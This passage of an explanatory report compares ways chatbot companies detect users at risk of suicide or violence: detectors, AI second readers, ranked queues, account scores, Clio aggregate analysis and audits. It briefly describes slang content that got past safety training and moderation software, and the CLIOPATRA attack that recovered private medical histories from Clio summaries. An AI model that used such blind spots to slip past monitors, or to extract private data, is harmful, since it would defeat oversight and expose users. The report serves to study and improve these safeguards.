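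*WebOverlay* (2026) measured that loss in a much simpler task, finding pop-ups that cover web pages. A fast first screen that sent 47% of the pages to a slower model missed 31% of the pop-ups. To catch 95% of them, it had to send 89% of the pages, which saved little work. The paper recommends running the slower model on every page when a missed pop-up matters. A language model would probably sort conversations better than this screen sorted web pages, but a company has to measure that on its own traffic.

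A second model also may not improve the verdicts. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), most two-stage chains in one group were no more accurate than the better of their two models alone. The best result in that group came from a chain that sorted users' requests by intent. It sent a quarter of the items to the larger model and got 93.2% right, compared with 91.2% for the larger model alone, a gap that could be due to chance. The main benefit of such a chain is that the slower, more expensive model processes fewer items.

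### When two readers share a blind spot

The general rule for three stages uses conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

$$P(\text{confirmed}) = P(D) \times P(M \mid D) \times P(H \mid D, M)$$

Here $D$ means that the detector flags a true case, $M$ that the model would pass it on and $H$ that a reviewer would confirm it. The rule holds whenever the company measures each rate on the cases that reach that stage. But developers often test each tool separately, on the same set of conversations. Multiplying those separate rates gives the right answer only if the errors are independent, so that the model is equally likely to pass on a true case whether or not the detector flagged it.

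This assumption fails when the tools share a weakness. If one true case in ten is in slang that neither tool handles well, the detector and the model might each catch 94% of the ordinary cases and 54% of those in slang, which still averages 90%. In this example, reviewers confirm 85% of the cases that reach them.

| True cases | Number | Pass both tools | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
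| Ordinary language | 1,350,000 | 88% | 75% |
| Slang | 150,000 | 29% | 25% |
| All | 1,500,000 | 82% | 70% |

The overall rate is slightly better than the 69% in the first example, because the detector has already missed many of the cases that the model would have dropped. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would not see that three out of four people who write in slang get no response.

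The blind spot does more damage if the company uses the model to check what the detector missed. If the two tools' errors were independent, the model would recognise 135,000 of the 150,000 missed cases, but in this example it recognises only 113,000. If the company corrected for the model's 90% sensitivity, it would estimate 126,000 misses, 24,000 too few. If neither tool could recognise the slang at all, the check would find none of the cases that use it.

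*LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a moderation tool built for Singapore, gives an example of unsafe content in local acronyms and slang that got past both a chatbot's safety training and OpenAI's moderation software. Minority languages can cause the same problem if both systems were trained mostly on English. Two reviewers may both miss slow deterioration, even if they understand every word, because each sees only one conversation. Rereading that conversation more carefully won't show them what was said in earlier ones.

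The detector and the second reader can also raise the same false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags a crime novelist's conversation, the second reader is likely to flag it too, so the queue may shrink much less than one would expect from testing each one separately.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two replies. They used five small open models with two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. The average correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors was 0.21. A formula like the design effect for repeated messages then gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information:

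$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

More capable judges shared even more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

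Using a second reader from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped about as much between developers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built only to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made, so chaining the two kinds improved accuracy very little.

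Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information in Hossain and colleagues' tests. When they added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers. A weaker model may therefore be a poor choice for making decisions but useful for finding a stronger model's mistakes. None of these experiments tested judgements of whether a user is in danger, where the models' mistakes could overlap more or less.

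### A queue ranked by risk

In a ranked queue, which some crisis lines use, reviewers read the highest-scoring cases first. The company can run it with any number of reviewers, but cases they don't reach go unread. The table uses invented numbers for a team of 50 that can read 300 cases an hour. Reviewers take cases with the same score in random order.

| Software's rating | Cases per hour | True cases | Cases read | True cases left unread |
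|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 400 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| Low | 400 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Ranking here lets reviewers reach 100 true cases an hour, compared with 49 if they read in order of arrival. But the middle group contains more people in danger than the high group, and it accounts for 40 of the 48 whom reviewers don't reach.

A medium-priority case, such as an ambiguous question about pills that would take a reviewer two minutes to resolve, can wait indefinitely because new urgent cases keep going ahead of it. Computer scientists call this *starvation*. A common remedy is *ageing*, which raises a case's priority the longer it waits. Ageing helps after a short surge, but if 900 cases arrive every hour and the team can read 300, it only changes which 600 go unread.

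The company also learns nothing about the cases it never opens. It could use 30 of the 300 readings on a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unread. Those 30 readings would find about three true cases an hour, compared with six if they went to middle-rated cases, but they would let the company estimate how many people its ranking puts too low.

### Deciding which cases need a person

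A high risk score doesn't always mean that a case needs human judgement. Software may recognise an explicit suicide plan as well as any reviewer. *Learning to defer* is a branch of machine learning in which software learns when to decide for itself and when to pass a case to a person. It compares how likely each is to be wrong:

| Conversation | Software wrong | Reviewer wrong | Errors avoided per 100 readings |
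|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit plan | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Dark joke without context | 45% | 40% | 5 |
| Indirect talk of suicide in local slang | 30% | 10% | 20 |

These rates are made up. A queue ranked by risk would start with the explicit plan, and software that deferred whenever it was unsure would start with the joke. A reviewer's time does most good on the conversation in slang. If some errors are worse than others, the system can compare expected harm, written here as $L$:

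$$\text{send case } x \text{ to a person if} \quad L_{\text{software}}(x) - L_{\text{reviewer}}(x) > \lambda$$

The threshold $\lambda$ represents the value of a reviewer's time. When reviewers are scarce, the company raises $\lambda$ until the team can read every case above it.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person can take in a given period, such as a day. According to the paper, balancing the work over a month isn't the same as balancing it daily. A chat company with a one-hour target would need periods shorter than a day, because spare capacity on Tuesday afternoon can't be used for cases that arrive on Saturday night.

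People's accuracy also changes during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that considers how much work a person has already done when deciding whether to send them another case. The company can fix the share of cases that software handles alone, at about 40%, for example. The system could then stop sending the hardest conversations to someone who had been reading for six hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also deals with experts who change over time.

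These methods all require knowing how often reviewers are wrong about each kind of case. A company that has never measured its reviewers' misses can't estimate $L_{\text{reviewer}}$, and if it treats their past verdicts as correct, the software will send cases to them too readily. Existing rules may also limit the approach. OpenAI promises that a person will read every case before it notifies a trusted contact, so its software can't send that message alone, however obvious the danger.

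### Scores that build up over time

An account score combines evidence from many conversations, so it can detect a decline that no single message reveals. It also reduces false flags, because an innocent user may write one alarming message but rarely does so day after day. However, it flags users later because the evidence takes time to accumulate.

In the next example, every user writes daily. The software gives an alarming score to a harmless user on 5% of days and to a user in danger on 60% of days. Each day's score is independent of the day before. The company can flag an account after one alarming day or wait for several in a row.

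| Alarming days in a row required | Harmless users flagged within a week | People in danger flagged within a week | Average wait for those in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.8% | 1.7 days |
| 2 | 1.4% | 86% | 4.4 days |
| 3 | 0.06% | 54% | 9.1 days |

Requiring three days almost eliminates false flags but misses nearly half of the people in danger in the first week. Real days aren't independent, so waiting would remove fewer false flags than the table shows.

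A system that scores people over weeks of conversations would send reviewers fewer cases, but each would take longer because reviewers would have to read those conversations to understand the score. The company would also have to keep sensitive records about people who may never be in danger.

Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, tested the timing of alerts on Reddit users. In this public competition, software receives a user's discussions one round at a time and must decide when, if ever, to label the user as depressed. It can't withdraw the label later. Chiu first compared several rules on 179 users, 20 of whom were depressed:

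| Rule | False alarms | Depressed users missed | Median round of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, three rounds in a row | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Stricter threshold in early rounds | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned timing rule, three rounds in a row | 16 | 3 | 6 |

The stricter rule avoided four false alarms that the fixed threshold raised, but its typical alert came eight rounds later and it missed two depressed users. The learned rule flagged one user with clear signs at round 7 but didn't flag another, whose signs grew gradually, until round 18.

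Waiting couldn't remove every false alarm. Nine users without depression scored above 0.90 throughout because they wrote about the illness with empathy. Better context can replace some of the waiting. On the official test of 523 users, a learned rule that also used other people's posts reached 80% precision, with a median alert at round 8. The stricter rule reached 77% precision, with a median alert at round 14, although it caught slightly more of the depressed users.

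Depression develops more slowly than a suicide plan, and the competition's scoring reflects that. Its formula adds almost no penalty for delay until shortly before round 50, when a late alert receives half the penalty of a miss. Chiu's system also never raises an alert before round 5. In a crisis service, that rule would block an alert even if a person's first message were explicit about suicide.

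Common Sense Media suspects that ChatGPT's parental alerts depend on history in a similar way, although its tests can't confirm this. A company could avoid the worst delays by sending explicit plans to a reviewer immediately and adding ambiguous signs to the account's score. Immediate review would still produce false alarms, but only over explicit statements.

History also helps the chatbot. OpenAI tested the short safety notes that carry context from one conversation to another. With the notes, safe replies from its then default model improved by 39% on difficult invented cases involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% on those involving harm to others. OpenAI measured what the chatbot wrote, so these results don't show whether reviewers would receive better or earlier flags.

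### Clio and its successors

Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many users without requiring staff to read anyone's conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from Anthropic. One language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and a description. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

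With Clio, analysts see only groups of conversations, so a small team can survey millions of them. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, analysing one conversation from each of 1 billion users would cost about $490,000. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category.

Clio can find problems that are invisible in any one conversation. It revealed a large group of accounts all requesting search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam.

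It also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's detectors. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the detectors flagged each group of conversations with a language model's rating of how worrying the group was. The detectors had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations. The same method might reveal many users expressing despair in words that a suicide detector fails to recognise. But the comparison treated the language model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that the model and the detectors both made.

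Clio groups similar conversations, and one person's crisis is usually too rare to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, may misread slang or sarcasm, and can't prove that a problem is absent. Anthropic could use it to learn that many users talk about loneliness, but not to identify which of them plans to attempt suicide that night.

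For safety investigations, Anthropic turned off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff could then trace the results to individual accounts, and designated reviewers could read flagged conversations. This makes aggregate analysis another way to select people for review, and users lose some of the privacy that made the method attractive.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on real conversations with Claude.

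Summaries can also leak private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations. A separate audit for Anthropic's pilot failed to identify any user, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit assumed weaker attackers.

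*Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This protects users better than telling a model to omit private details. But the result must also look almost the same whether or not a particular person is in danger, so such a system can't find that person.

### Handing over to a counsellor or a chosen contact

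Any of these designs can lead to a live handover, in which a counsellor joins the conversation, or to a message to someone the user has chosen. They differ mainly in how quickly. A ranked queue may reach an urgent case within minutes, while an account score may need days of evidence. A random audit may select someone long after the crisis, and aggregate analysis can't lead to a handover until staff trace a pattern back to an account.

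Common Sense Media (2025) argued that chatbots should quickly refer teenagers with mental health problems to human care instead of continuing the conversation. A chosen contact makes that possible only if the contact is set up in advance. At OpenAI, the user must name an adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. OpenAI allows one contact per account and warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

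Offering users a live counsellor wouldn't require a reviewer to approve each case. The chatbot could make the offer as soon as the detector flagged a user, and the user would decide whether to accept. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary offer, which is much less serious than a mistaken message to a parent. But if one in ten of the 11.3 million flagged users accepted, and each conversation lasted as long as the average crisis call in Texas, the service would need about 9,300 counsellors.

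Handover to a human can't help people the software misses, because they are never offered it. A button that let any user ask for one at any time would help some of them, but not those unwilling to ask.

### Finding the cases a system has missed

Counting flags and confirmed cases will not reveal people whom the system overlooked. One way to find them is to take a random sample of the cases that each stage rejected and have careful reviewers read them again. The work this takes varies enormously in the tiered example:

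| Where reviewers look | True cases missed there | Readings needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the detector never flagged | 150,000 | 6,600 |
| Flags the language model dropped | 135,000 | 71 |
| Cases that reviewers dismissed | 182,000 | 4 |

The last row assumes that reviewers also dismissed all the false alarms they saw. Rereading 400 of their dismissals would take about 67 hours and uncover roughly 100 people in danger. A company that says it can't afford to look for missed cases can therefore at least check its reviewers. It still has to sample unflagged conversations, because some kinds of danger appear only there.

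A second detector can narrow the search for missed cases. In the Ash audit, a language model read 20,000 conversations separately from the live safety classifier and flagged 800. The classifier had missed 344 of these, and clinicians confirmed suicide risk or self-harm in 80 of those. Even if all 456 conversations flagged by both systems were true cases, the classifier had caught at most 85% of the true cases among the 800. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. The two systems evidently missed different cases, as a company should want from a backup.

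*Planted cases* are invented conversations with known answers. They test the whole system when staff put them into ordinary traffic, but only the reviewers when staff put them directly into the review queue. If reviewers recognise 85 of 100 planted cases, their true sensitivity is probably between 76% and 91%. Reading all 100 takes about 17 hours.

The result is only as good as the invented cases. If the people who built the detector also write the tests, both may leave out the same slang. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), for example, varies its ten simulated users by suicide risk, from none to immediate, and by how openly they disclose it. A company could also ask people from different countries and age groups to write more cases.

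In the same study, three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it. In a review team, *blind second reading* means the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's verdict. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has dismissed the case will find it easier to agree than to disagree.

Two independent readings can even give an estimate of the cases that both people missed. Statisticians call this *capture–recapture*, because biologists use it to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 true cases, another finds 75 in the same set, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is:

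$$\frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

Together the two reviewers found 95 different cases out of an estimated 100, so about five are missing. The method again assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the set also contained 30 cases in a dialect that neither reviewer understood, the estimate would still be 100, but the true number would be 130.

Investigators can find such a gap by going back through a person's conversations after a suicide or an attack to see where the system failed. On the podcast CrisisTalk, Hepburn interviewed Laura Reiley, whose daughter died by suicide. A friend later thought to check the daughter's ChatGPT log and found that she had told the chatbot she would kill herself after Thanksgiving. She had not confided in her human therapist. Investigators would need to know whether the software flagged the message, whether a person read it and whether anyone could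 have contacted her family. To answer these questions, a company has to record the decisions made at each stage, which creates another store of very private information.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows why investigators should look beyond the reviewers. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province's claim that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety team rests on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. If the whistleblowers are right, none of the six designs would have prevented the failure, because the system had already found the case.

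Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they leave out any harm that nobody connected to a chatbot, even a death. Investigators who know the outcome may find an old message much clearer than it could have seemed at the time.

The final table compares how each design copes with four kinds of danger when a company uses it alone.

| Design | Sudden, explicit crisis | Slang, code or a minority language | Slow deterioration | New problem among many users |
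|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Misses almost everyone | Can reveal it if reviewers understand the language | Can reveal it if reviewers read weeks of history | Reveals it once it is common enough |
| Human review of every flag | Catches most cases if there are enough staff | Misses what the detector can't understand | Misses it if the detector reads one conversation at a time | Misses it if the detector doesn't recognise it |
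| Language model as second reader | Catches most, but loses some at each stage | May lose even more if both tools share the weakness | Misses it if both tools read only one conversation | The model may drop what the detector flags by luck |
| Queue ranked by risk | Reaches it quickly if the score is high | A low score may leave it unread | A middling score may leave it waiting | Low scores may hide it |
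| Account score over time | May respond too late | Misses it unless other signs build up | Best chance of catching it | Misses it if the score ignores the relevant signs |
| Aggregate analysis | Can't find the person | Can reveal it if many users share it and the model understands it | Misses one person's decline | Best chance of catching it |
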